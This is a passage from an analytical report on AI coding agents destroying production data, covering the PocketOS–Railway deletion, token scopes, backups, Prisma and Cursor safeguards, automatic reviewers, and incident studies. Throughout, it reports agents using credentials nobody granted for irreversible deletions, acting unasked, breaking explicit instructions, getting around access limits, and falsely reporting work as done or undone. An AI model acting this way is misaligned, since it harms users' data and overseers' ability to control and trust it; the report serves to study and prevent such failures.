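Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out their requests. A script that creates and removes test databases all day cannot wait for a person to approve each deletion. But a soft delete doesn't make the script wait, since it only requires Railway to store the data for two more days.

Railway's staff already knew that the API deleted volumes without a delay. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost production data through the same type of request, as antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) on Railway's forum. Two volumes were attached in the same place, which stopped the database from starting, and the customer deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer doesn't mention an agent and appears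 to have sent the request personally, so the missing delay also put data at risk when people made the requests themselves. Railway seems to have treated the loss as a consequence of documented behaviour.

Within days of Crane's post, Railway made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May. If this delay had been in place on 24 April, the agent's request would probably still have taken the database offline, but Crane could have restored it himself, perhaps the same afternoon.

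A complaint from August 2026 suggests that the change has lasted. A customer kept trying to delete volumes through Railway's tools, which reported success each time although the volumes stayed in the list. meirelon later acknowledged in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the deletions had worked and Railway was holding the volumes for 48 hours. It took the customer five attempts to find this out, because the success message didn't mention the delay. An agent could misread the message in the same way and try something more drastic. That month, Railway still described the deletion as permanent in its API documentation, so someone who had deleted the wrong volume and looked there might have given up on data that Railway still had.

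The soft delete doesn't cover every way of losing data. The grace period applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones, which stay in place but lose their contents. A customer learned this after replacing a database volume by mistake in May, according to the reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*. The soft delete also doesn't help if an agent logs in to the database and deletes its tables. For data that people rarely use, 48 hours is short. If an agent deletes an archive on a Friday afternoon, Railway will erase it on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone has noticed.

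### How much the token allowed

Crane writes that Railway's customers cannot limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it has full control. Abdelwahab counters that Railway already had four levels of access.

Railway's *Public API* describes four levels of API access. An account token allows anything its owner can do, in every workspace they belong to. A workspace token is limited to one workspace, which holds a team's projects, and a project token is limited to one environment within a project. OAuth is for outside applications, which ask the user to approve a set of permissions. Crane had created an account token, the broadest type.

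Crane was therefore wrong that customers couldn't limit tokens by environment. An agent with only a project token for staging could not have used it on production. But he was largely right that customers couldn't limit tokens by operation. He needed a token that could only manage web addresses, and none of the token types that customers can create in the dashboard is that limited.

It is also unclear whether a narrower token would have saved his data. He was probably managing the addresses of live services, so a project token would have had to cover production. Railway doesn't specify whether such a token can delete a volume. A project token may also not have been enough to manage addresses. In the forum thread *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, the user lofimit reports that some changes to a service's settings require at least a workspace token. If managing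 addresses does too, the narrowest token he could have used would have given access to everything in PocketOS's workspace.

Abdelwahab admits that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. In the form for creating a token, users pick a workspace from a menu, and choosing "No workspace" creates an account token that works in all of them. Someone in a hurry could easily mistake this for the most restricted option.

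On this point Railway only promised to "take another look". In December 2026 its documentation still describes the same menu and levels of access. Administrators can now see and revoke all of their workspace's tokens, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026). Previously, only the person who created a token could do this. The new list helps a team find forgotten workspace tokens, but Crane's was an account token. Railway invalidated all old tokens of every type in October 2026 after an unrelated attack on its systems, as Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident Report*.

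### Two sets of backups

Crane argues that a copy stored in the same volume as the original is not a backup. He quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and says the company had buried it. Railway's *Backups* lists the warning near the end, under "Caveats". These backups are snapshots that share unchanged data with the volume, so they take up little space. They help if a faulty update damages the data, but not if the volume is wiped. Well before the incident, a customer worried about wiping production by accident had raised this problem in tlonny's thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

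Abdelwahab doesn't deny this, but says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failures and natural disasters, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. He writes that the agent's request triggered a chain of deletions in Railway's records, which made "the backups" look unavailable in the dashboard, but he doesn't specify which backups he means. Most likely, Crane lost the backups he could see and Railway had others he didn't know about, much as AWS had in Grigorev's case.

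If Railway had these copies all along, it is strange that it couldn't tell Crane for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible. It is also strange that an employee told antjanlaban, who had asked for any backup from Railway's infrastructure, only that the deletion was permanent. That employee may not have known about the disaster backups, or recovering one customer's database from them may take so much work that Railway does it only in exceptional cases. Abdelwahab doesn't explain how the recovery worked or how often Railway makes these copies. Other customers can't count on the same help, since few of them could draw as much attention as Crane did.

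Railway now delays the deletion of a volume's backups too, so a customer who restores a volume in time should get both back. After the incident, Railway also wrote in a reply to document8n, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, that it was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion couldn't remove both. But the warning about wiping was still in the documentation in December 2026, so Railway has either not finished this work or not extended it to wiped volumes.

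Customers who use Postgres, a popular database program, can also restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, using a feature that continuously copies changes to separate storage (Railway, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*). Since September 2026, they have also been able to do this from the command line (Railway, *Changelog #0306*, 2026). Restoring the database this way would help after an agent deleted tables inside it. But according to the guide, if someone deletes the volume or the project, only copies that the customer has exported elsewhere survive.

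The guide then gives a recipe for nightly exports that stores them in the same project, although it mentions storage outside Railway as an alternative. In its reply to document8n, Railway had advised against relying on exports kept in the same project, because whatever destroys the project could destroy them too. document8n thought it excessive to set up and monitor a second provider just to back up the first, and many small companies probably feel the same until they lose data.

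### Railway's products for agents

Much of the rest of Abdelwahab's post describes products that Railway already had, not changes it made in response to the deletion. They include an assistant in the dashboard, written instructions that outside agents can load, and a connector that lets tools such as Cursor and Claude Code manage a customer's projects.

Crane seems to be mistaken in claiming that the connector uses the same authorisation model that had just failed him. According to Abdelwahab, the user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and the resulting tokens expire quickly. Railway (2026) had released this kind of access in January. An agent connected this way doesn't need a long-lived token in a file, where another agent might find it. Its permissions can still be broad, though, because Railway lets outside applications request the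 administrator role for a workspace.

Abdelwahab also writes that the connector has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This is an overstatement, because deleting a volume was a standard API operation when the agent used it at PocketOS. A fixed set of tools protects customers only if it leaves out irreversible actions or if something outside the model delays them.

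Railway's own assistant has the second kind of protection, because it must submit destructive changes for the user to review. In May 2026 a customer asked it why a database had crashed. The customer then reported, in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), that the assistant had erased the volume and suggested restoring a backup, which the customer didn't have. An automated reply from Railway pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed both the deletion and the replacement as "Discarded", so neither had taken effect. Like Cursor's agent, the assistant had chosen a drastic repair. It apparently described the repair as finished when it had only proposed it, but the review step kept the data safe.

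Railway has since made it easier to give agents broad access. By November 2026, it was advertising a one-line command that sets up its tools for an agent and leaves the agent "signed in as you". A user who runs the command may be giving the agent all of their own permissions, including permission to delete production systems.

### Crane's five demands

Crane ended his post with five minimum requirements for companies that encourage agents to use APIs capable of destroying data. Railway had met some of them by December 2026.

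| Crane's demand | Railway's response |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself | A 48-hour soft delete instead |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | Environment limits already existed; customers still can't create a token for one kind of operation; a clearer choice promised |
| Backups outside the volume they protect | Delayed deletion of backups; an optional continuous copy for Postgres; wiping a volume still deletes its backups |
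| Published recovery times | None in the blog post or the backup documentation |
| Protection that doesn't rely on the model's instructions | The soft delete, which applies to every request to delete a volume |

Replacing confirmation with a soft delete was a reasonable choice. If confirmation means typing the volume's name, an agent can do that as easily as a person can. Sending a code to someone's phone would be harder for an agent to get around, but it would also hold up scripts that delete test volumes at night. People also approve bad requests, as Grigorev did. A soft delete still helps when the agent and the person supervising it are both wrong. Its main disadvantage is that the service can go down before anyone notices the deletion, whereas a refused confirmation would have kept PocketOS running.

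Recovery times have received less attention, but knowing the recovery time would have helped Crane a great deal that weekend. If he had known that the data would be back on Monday, he could have told the rental firms to keep paper records until then, and they might not have spent Saturday rebuilding three months of bookings. Railway may be unwilling to promise a recovery time for a procedure intended for natural disasters, but it could at least tell customers whether they can request the procedure.

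### Changes at PocketOS and Cursor

Crane does not appear to have published a list of changes at PocketOS. His post covers the immediate work of restoring the old backup, rebuilding records and contacting lawyers. He advises other customers to check what their tokens can do and not to rely on Railway's backups as their only copy. He may well have done both himself, but readers can't verify this the way they can verify Grigorev's six safeguards.

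He soon became friendlier towards Railway. On the Saturday he had suggested that readers reconsider using it, but when he announced the recovery two days later, he wrote that he had always loved its service and wanted to help improve its tools. He also told ABC News that the incident hadn't changed his overall view of AI, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

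Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when it reported the recovery. Railway's post describes only the company's own changes and products, but 6abc mistakenly says it sets out new guardrails that Cursor now uses.

### Who was responsible

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and backup architecture for the deletion, but not PocketOS. Abdelwahab puts more weight on how agents behave, though he accepts that Railway's token form was unclear and its API unforgiving. A commenter in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, blames Crane, writing that customers should be fine if they don't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, treats the poorly supervised agent as only one of several causes. This view is the most useful because four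 organisations each controlled something that could have prevented or reduced the loss.

PocketOS controlled where it kept its token and its backups. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known it could delete volumes, which is believable, given how little Railway did to warn him. The backups are harder to excuse, because other businesses depended on PocketOS's data every day and its latest usable copy was three months old. A nightly export to another provider would have limited the loss from the same deletion to about a day of bookings.

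Cursor controlled the harness that carried out the agent's commands. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that can stop actions that would destroy production environments. He doesn't report whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the request or whether PocketOS had switched approvals off, and without this it is hard to tell how much of the fault was in the product and how much in its setup. (He also cites an earlier fault in Cursor's Plan Mode, but doesn't claim that the agent was in that mode.)

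Crane writes that the agent broke its written safety rules, but the most specific rule the agent quoted forbids destructive Git commands. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. A broader rule might have helped, though the agent could have broken that one too. Blocking network access until someone approves it, as OpenAI's Codex does by default for shell commands, would have stopped the request or at least shown it to a person first.

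Anthropic controlled the model's training. The model looked for a credential that nobody had given it for the task, then used it to do something irreversible that nobody had requested. Crane stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's best model, so nobody could tell him he should have used a better one. He left the model's share of responsibility for a later post. Anthropic can presumably make this behaviour less common through training, but it can't guarantee that a model will never do it, so companies that give models access to live systems have to allow for mistakes.

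Railway was in the best position to prevent the loss. One change to its API could protect all its customers, including those who had never read the warning about backups and those who delete the wrong volume by hand. Railway also had the clearest warning, since its staff had explained the missing delay on API deletions to a customer who had lost data eleven days earlier. The dashboard already had the delay, so extending it to the API was probably not very difficult, and Railway did so within days of Crane's post.

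Each organisation also had only part of the evidence. PocketOS had the agent's session and knew its own settings, while Railway had the record of the request and the details of the recovery. Crane and Abdelwahab wrote separate accounts, partly to defend their companies. A joint postmortem could have established why the agent named the production volume and whether anyone had a chance to stop it. Railway could also have used it to explain why PocketOS got its data back when antjanlaban had been told that deletion was permanent.

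## Changes made by the makers of coding agents and database tools

A team that loses data to an agent can change its own setup, but only the toolmaker can change what a command does for every user. Railway made such a change after the PocketOS deletion, and Sketch made one by giving its agent a way to copy code exactly. The database company Prisma and the makers of the main coding agents have also changed their products, sometimes in response to a particular incident. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' announcements and documentation, and from user complaints, few of which outsiders have checked.

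### Prisma's reset command

Prisma's software keeps a database's structure consistent with an app's code. The developer lists the tables and fields the app needs, and Prisma writes a migration, a file of commands that changes the database to match. Older versions planned each migration by rerunning all the earlier ones in a temporary database to work out what the real database should look like. If someone had changed the real database by hand, the two didn't match, and for years Prisma responded by offering to reset the real database, which wipes it.

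A reset does little harm on a developer's own computer, where the data is only there for testing, but the software didn't check whether the database was a production one. A reset is an attractive option for an agent because it clears the error whatever caused it. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes an agent's goal as "a green exit code", the signal that a command has succeeded. After a reset, the failed command will probably succeed. The missing data doesn't produce an error message, so the agent may carry on without any sign that something went wrong.

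Prisma stopped offering to reset the database in version 6.5. Version 6.15, released in August 2025, a month after the Replit deletion, began to detect when Claude Code, Cursor, Replit's agent or one of several others was running it. Prisma (2025) announced that it would then ask for explicit confirmation before a forced reset. In a later version of this check, the command stops and the agent has to explain the danger, check whether the database is in production, and get the user's consent. According to Prisma's documentation, the agent itself reports that consent when it reruns the command. The software doesn't verify that the user agreed, so the check depends on the model asking.

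Version 8, released in July 2026, has no reset command and no scratch database. Older versions erased the scratch database without asking at the start of every run. Some hosting companies made users supply its address themselves, and anyone who pasted in the production address by mistake would lose the live data just by planning a migration. Madden mentions a developer who found every production table empty ten minutes into an agent session in July 2026, and implies that this mistake was the cause, but doesn't show it.

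The new version plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database, the current one and the intended one, without connecting to any database. Each database stores a record of which description it matches, and each migration specifies which description it must start from. If the two descriptions differ, the migration does not run. Madden writes that this stops a migration whenever the settings file points to the wrong database. That seems too strong, because development and production may match just after a release, and the migration would then run on either.

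Prisma also checks each step of a migration before and after it runs. To add a phone number column, for example, it checks that the column doesn't exist, then adds it and checks that it exists. If the second check fails, Prisma abandons the migration and leaves the database unchanged. It labels every step that destroys data, so a team can set its release software to hold those migrations for a person to read.

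An agent can still delete data through Prisma 8. A shortcut for development databases stops if a change would destroy data and lists exactly what would be lost, but the agent can rerun it with an option that accepts the listed losses. The agent that deleted 87 tables would presumably have had to accept a list naming them, whereas the older override accepted any loss without naming it. Madden argues that emptying a whole database now requires first emptying its description, a change reviewers would see. But an agent could edit the description and apply it in the same session, before anyone reviewed the edit.

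The redesign makes some ordinary work slower. A developer who wants to discard test data and start again no longer has a single command for it, and someone who has changed a database by hand has to reconcile the differences rather than erase them. Version 8 also lacks some features of version 7, so some existing apps can't upgrade yet and keep the old commands. Madden, whose piece is partly a product announcement, says little about these drawbacks.

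### Tool failures and agent failures

Madden writes of such incidents, "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." Prisma's history supports this, since a person who trusted the tool's advice could have lost the same data. Railway's history does too, since a customer apparently deleted the wrong volume without using an agent and couldn't recover it. But Madden's examples also include the loss of Alexey Grigorev's database, which Prisma 8 would not have prevented because Terraform deleted it.

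A data loss involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 is harder to blame on tools. The developer Bruno Lemos asked the model for a small set of test data to try out an app on his own computer. According to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), the model created the data and ran its tests, then began cleaning up data without being asked and deleted his production database. Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier. He wrote that no other model had ever done this to him.

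One developer's experience doesn't show that the model was unusually dangerous, but OpenAI had warned about this behaviour two weeks before release. Сизов (2026) reports in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that, in the company's tests, the model tended to treat actions as allowed unless the user had clearly forbidden them. In one case inside OpenAI, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated by software). The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted their working files. It stopped when the user objected, but some unsaved work may have been lost.

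No error message seems to have suggested those substitutes, and a more cautious model would have asked. A tool with a soft delete could have made the mistake reversible, but the model's choice still contributed to the incident. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a process that has the production password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans a service that runs migrations remotely, so that neither the agent nor the developer needs that password. In July the service was "coming soon", and only for databases that Prisma hosts.

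In the best-known loss with GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex deleted most of the files in the Mac home folder of Matt Shumer, an AI startup founder. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated a handful of such reports. He found that the deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access, without a sandbox or automatic reviewer, and the model confused the home folder with a temporary one (quoted in Willison, 2026). This finding doesn't seem to explain Lemos's loss, since a production database is unlikely to be in a home folder.

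Sottiaux promised to change Codex's standing instructions, steer users towards safer settings and add safeguards to the harness, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). By August, OpenAI had added new instructions, stricter automatic checks on risky deletions and extra safety training, Daily News reported in *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Of these three changes, only the checks could catch the mistake if the model made it again, but the article is a brief second-hand summary and doesn't explain how they work.

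Steering users towards the sandbox may be difficult if it gets in their way. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports turning on full access because Codex couldn't create files in the sandbox without running scripts, and then losing about 240 gigabytes of data. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a later complaint about the newer model GPT-6 Sol, the user lasertiger puts the cost at more than $10,000. This is one user's unconfirmed account, but it suggests that the summer's changes didn't end drastic actions by agents.

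### What users thought they had restricted

Users may not know which of an agent's restrictions the software enforces and which are only written instructions. In a November study, *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) examined public fault reports for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A script ranked 1,161 reports by whether they seemed to describe a consequential action, a restriction the user expected, and an attempt to stop or repair the damage. Yan screened 106 reports, mostly from the top of the ranking, and reconstructed 30 episodes. For each, Yan compared what the user had relied on with what the software enforced.

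| Gap between belief and enforcement | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Claude Code applied a folder's safety rules to one way of opening files but not another |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced limit | 5 | Gemini CLI deleted thousands of current notes after a user asked to see a list first |
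| The user didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in the records of ten code changes |
| The user understood an enforced limit correctly, but it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI deleted a branch of a project although it listed a rule against this as active |

Yan concludes that most of these failures should be addressed by showing users what each control covers, because more reliable controls would not have helped. The folder rules worked as designed, but the user still had a corrupted file that spread to the backups before anyone noticed.

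The split between 17 and 3 depends on one person's judgement, because Yan did all the classification and skipped a planned consistency check. Another researcher might say that safety rules that don't load are simply broken. The counts also can't be read as rates, because Yan favoured well-documented reports, several episodes share a technical fault, and new kinds of fault were still turning up when Yan stopped reading.

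No user in the 30 episodes noticed a problem before the action began, and 16 noticed only after it had done damage. The first figure is less striking because Yan included only reports in which something consequential had happened, which probably excluded users who refused a bad command in time.

Users' attempts to intervene contained the problem fully in six episodes, partly in eight and not at all in another eight. In the rest, the user didn't try to intervene or the result is unclear from the report. One person typed "STOP" while Gemini CLI was making unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing, then reversed its changes without checking whether this would discard unsaved work. In three episodes, the restrictions were so strict that agents couldn't carry out actions the user had clearly authorised.

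In the reports that describe what users did next, most users relied less on the agent to follow rules. One added an automatic check that runs before a sub-agent (a helper started by the main agent) writes anything. Others turned off features whose behavior they couldn't predict. Another moved the rules where the agent would always load them. Most reports end there, so they don't show whether the new habits lasted.

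There is less evidence about how the makers responded. Yan could confirm the cause from source code or from a product's maintainers in only four episodes. In one, after an interruption, the Codex desktop app showed an old point in a conversation as the latest, so users risked repeating finished work. OpenAI's developers merged a fix on 2 September 2026. The fix prevents new cases but doesn't repair conversations already stuck, and affected users had to edit the saved files by hand.

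### Cursor's Plan Mode

Cursor's Plan Mode, which Yan's study didn't cover, had a similar problem. Like Replit's mode of the same name, it is meant for planning without changing anything. In a version from late November 2025, the agent began carrying out an unfinished plan and created almost 50 files while the user was away, according to the forum report *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*.

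A more serious report, *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025), followed on 8 December. According to the user, who had asked the agent to deal with stuck processes on a remote machine, it deleted files on two machines, stopped tests that were running, and continued after being told to run nothing. The user wrote that most of this happened in Plan Mode. The agent wrote the detailed account at the user's request, so the details are uncertain, as they were when Jason Lemkin questioned Replit's agent. A Cursor employee called the problem "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", but asked for confirmation that the mode had been active when the commands ran.

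In early 2026 an employee explained the cause in the forum thread *Plan mode*. The agent still had all its tools in Plan Mode, and whether it planned or acted depended on how the model interpreted the user's messages, "not strict logic". The mode was mostly a written instruction, but users reasonably took it for an enforced limit because it had its own name. The employee recommended Ask mode for questions because the agent has only search tools in that mode.

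Cursor also had agents request changes of mode, and users could set it to accept or reject these requests automatically. By April, users were complaining about both blocked and unwanted switches. ibutab (2026), in *Cursor cant jump automatically to build mode anymore*, complained that Cursor now blocked every switch out of Plan Mode. An employee replied that the user had probably once told Cursor never to switch, and that users could not yet undo this. The same month, according to *I can't believe this bug is back again*, Cursor recorded a switch as rejected and then made it anyway. The user noticed before the agent edited any files.

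Cursor's staff had no date for a fix. They advised turning off automatic switching and adding "stay in plan mode" to messages, which an employee called "a bit of a hack". Cursor later added a setting that lets users clear an old refusal and get the confirmation prompt back. A more dependable fix would be for Plan Mode to withhold the tools that change files and run commands, but Cursor doesn't appear to have announced that change.

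### Automatic reviewers replace approval prompts

In October 2025, Cursor's agent needed approval for every terminal command by default, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. In May 2026 the company stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode, and a week later it made a mode called Auto-review the recommended default. *Run Modes* explains that Auto-review immediately runs commands the user has listed as safe and runs others in a sandbox if possible. A small model decides whether to allow the rest. Cursor also offers protection against automatic file deletion.

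These settings would probably have added one more check before the PocketOS deletion. Railway isn't among the addresses that sandboxed commands can reach by default, so the request would have gone to the reviewing model, which might have blocked it. File deletion protection presumably wouldn't have helped, because the agent was calling Railway's API. By default, Cursor's agent can still read files outside the current project without asking. Since October 2026 users have been able to require approval for this, but that would have kept the token from the agent only if the token was in a file outside the project. Cursor describes its modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

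Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026 for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

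By Anthropic's figures, about a tenth of the dangerous commands got past both the tester and auto mode. The testers were working on an unfamiliar project with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with access to a live database. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have used the two modes for different kinds of work. Anthropic benefits if people let Claude work for longer, though its results are consistent with the experience of Grigorev, who approved the command that deleted his platform.

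Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing sensitive operations by hand may be consistent with these results, because the same users who reject 3% of individual prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but they probably give one substantial decision more attention than a small one that follows dozens of others.

OpenAI has been slower to replace the human reviewer. In Codex, requests to go beyond the sandbox still go to the user by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the alternative, in which a second agent reviews these requests while the sandbox stays in place. The company configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* permits only sandboxed modes, which rules out full access, and restricts which network addresses Codex can reach. A business could copy these rules so that an engineer in a hurry can't switch the sandbox off.

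Running the agent on a separate machine avoids some of these decisions. Anthropic says that each session on Claude Code's web service runs in an isolated virtual machine with limited network access, and that the user's real GitHub credentials stay outside it. An agent there can't find a token forgotten on someone's laptop, but it could still misuse any production credentials the team gave it.

Only OpenAI, of the three companies, linked changes in agents' permissions to particular public incidents. Anthropic justifies its new default by citing its own tests and three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including one that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Cursor released Auto-review five weeks after the PocketOS deletion but doesn't mention the incident in its announcement. It may have already planned the feature, since Anthropic had released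 a similar one in March.

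## What larger collections of incidents show

The five best-documented cases are known because the people involved wrote about them or reporters obtained inside information. Researchers have since collected hundreds of other failures from bug reports, session logs and the news, which help show how typical the five are. None of the collections has a separate count of production incidents, so the number has to be inferred from other labels.

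### Failures that users reported

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on 16,586 issues (public bug reports and complaints) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human readers confirmed 547 as cases where an AI tool did unintended harm during ordinary work. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 221 of the 547 cases (40%), destroyed code or data without permission in 134 (24%) and got around access limits in 100 (18%). A case could be counted in more than one category.

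The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. But many of these failures would not count as production incidents. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session. In another, an agent set up an expensive cloud database for a tiny development dataset, and the user found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. Both failures harmed the users, but customers probably didn't notice either one.

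A developer using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service had an incident closer to the five cases. The developer told the agent to add code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and falsely reported that it had undone the change. It also added a library that didn't work with the hosting service, which crashed production and forced an emergency rollback.

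The severity ratings probably overstate permanent loss, because users often file an issue before they know what they can recover. Jason Lemkin, Alexey Grigorev and Jer Crane feared at first that their data was gone, but all three got it back. If they had filed issues on the first day, a reader would probably have rated the losses irreversible.

The study's findings on causes are weaker. The most common contributing factor, found in 45% of cases, is that the agent put its main task ahead of the user's restrictions, which mostly restates what happened. Public issues rarely include a full record of the agent's session, and some of the study's examples rely on agents' own accounts of what they did wrong. Over 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup, but agents may just do these tasks often. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate how often any task goes wrong.

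### Failures in ordinary sessions

People rarely complain publicly about small annoyances, so public reports miss many of them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, partly avoided this problem by studying 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 code repositories, whether or not anything had gone wrong. A language model searched the logs for moments when a developer objected to the agent's work or corrected it, and a second pass removed claims that the logs didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

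In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. In another, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, almost the same share as in the bug reports. The agents in the well-known cases were quite typical in that respect, but they were able to do unusually large amounts of damage. An agent that ignores "don't change this file" usually causes a few minutes of irritation, whereas at SaaStr the same kind of failure reached a live database.

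Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a company running 200 sessions a day would have one about every two weeks. This figure is very rough, because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 test cases, and a deletion discovered the next day might never appear in the log. The developers had also chosen to make their sessions public, so the study underrepresents private company projects, where agents are more likely to have access to customers' data.

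Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. Agents probably catch their own mistakes more often than that, because an error the agent fixed before anyone complained would not have counted as an episode.

The rate of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or falsely reporting progress. Agents that ran in a terminal caused damage outside the project in 8% of their damaging episodes, compared with 2% for agents built into a code editor, probably because people use terminal agents more for releases and for calling other services.

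### Catalogues of public incidents

Only a minority of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry describe an agent damaging a company's systems by mistake. Kumar and colleagues classify 285 as vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or attacks they demonstrated, and only five of these harmed anyone. Another 92 are failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm, but that group includes physical machines that steered themselves badly. Counting only generative AI systems that took the action themselves leaves 38 failures without an attacker, 34 of which caused real harm.

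The registry is not much help in judging how teams responded. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't reveal whether a safeguard worked, and the researchers couldn't establish for any record what access the agent's tools had. The researchers argue that security tests built only around attackers miss an important group of failures. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, and such a company might be expected to emphasise attacks instead.

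In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could open. They kept 199 in which an action chosen by an agent caused harm or served an attacker. Of these, 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32 of 72). The most common causes were agents acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23), and agents having authority that nobody had limited or checked (21).

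Only seven of the 72 incidents are attributed to an agent disregarding an explicit rule, a much smaller share than in the bug reports. Much of the difference probably comes from the labelling. Al Hasan and Biswas could give one failure several labels, while Wang and colleagues chose the single cause closest to the agent's decision. That choice also means a missing backup would never be listed as the cause of a data loss, even if having one would have limited the incident to a short interruption.

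| Collection | How a failure got in | Closest figure to production incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A user complained in public | No separate count among 547 failures |
| Tang and colleagues | A developer objected during a recorded session | About 49 episodes damaged something outside the project, 5 of them in a way that was hard to reverse |
| Kumar and colleagues | Someone published a failure, flaw or attack | 38 failures without an attacker in which generative AI acted |
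| Wang and colleagues | A published report blamed an agent's action | 62 incidents with real harm and no attacker |

These figures overlap and include agents that don't write code, so they can't be added up. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have failed more often, but people also used them more, and journalists had more reason to look for such stories.

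### Rebuilding the incidents

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the reported causes could produce the reported harm. AI agents built 108 offline replicas of 96 incidents. Almost all the replicas had a control version meant to lack only the condition the report blamed. In the Replit replica, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search during a code freeze. The project's tests use the same database as the live site and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes the live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

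Across all the replicas, five models from four companies caused the harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% of control runs. In the Replit replica, they wiped the live records in about half the runs, while the records stayed intact in all 15 control runs. This is good evidence that sharing a database between development and production is dangerous, and it supports Replit's decision to separate the two.

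The replica is weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin. According to Hackaday, his agent ran a command that changes a database's structure, not a set of tests. Two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, also went through the replica three times each, and neither deleted the records.

The paper's headline figure, that 89% of the 108 replicas reproduced the harm, also needs care because it combines three groups. Of the 108, 57 reproduced the harm with the five models, another 23 only with older or weaker models, and 16 only after the researchers changed something, such as giving the agent more steps or restoring a detail of the product. The remaining 12 never reproduced it, including versions of Grigorev's Terraform deletion and Amazon's Kiro incident.

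Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the 12 failed because the public reports describe the destructive command but not the session before it. In Grigorev's account, `terraform destroy` looked like a reasonable way to remove duplicates because of what had happened in the previous hour, so a replica that starts with the command leaves out the reasons for choosing it.

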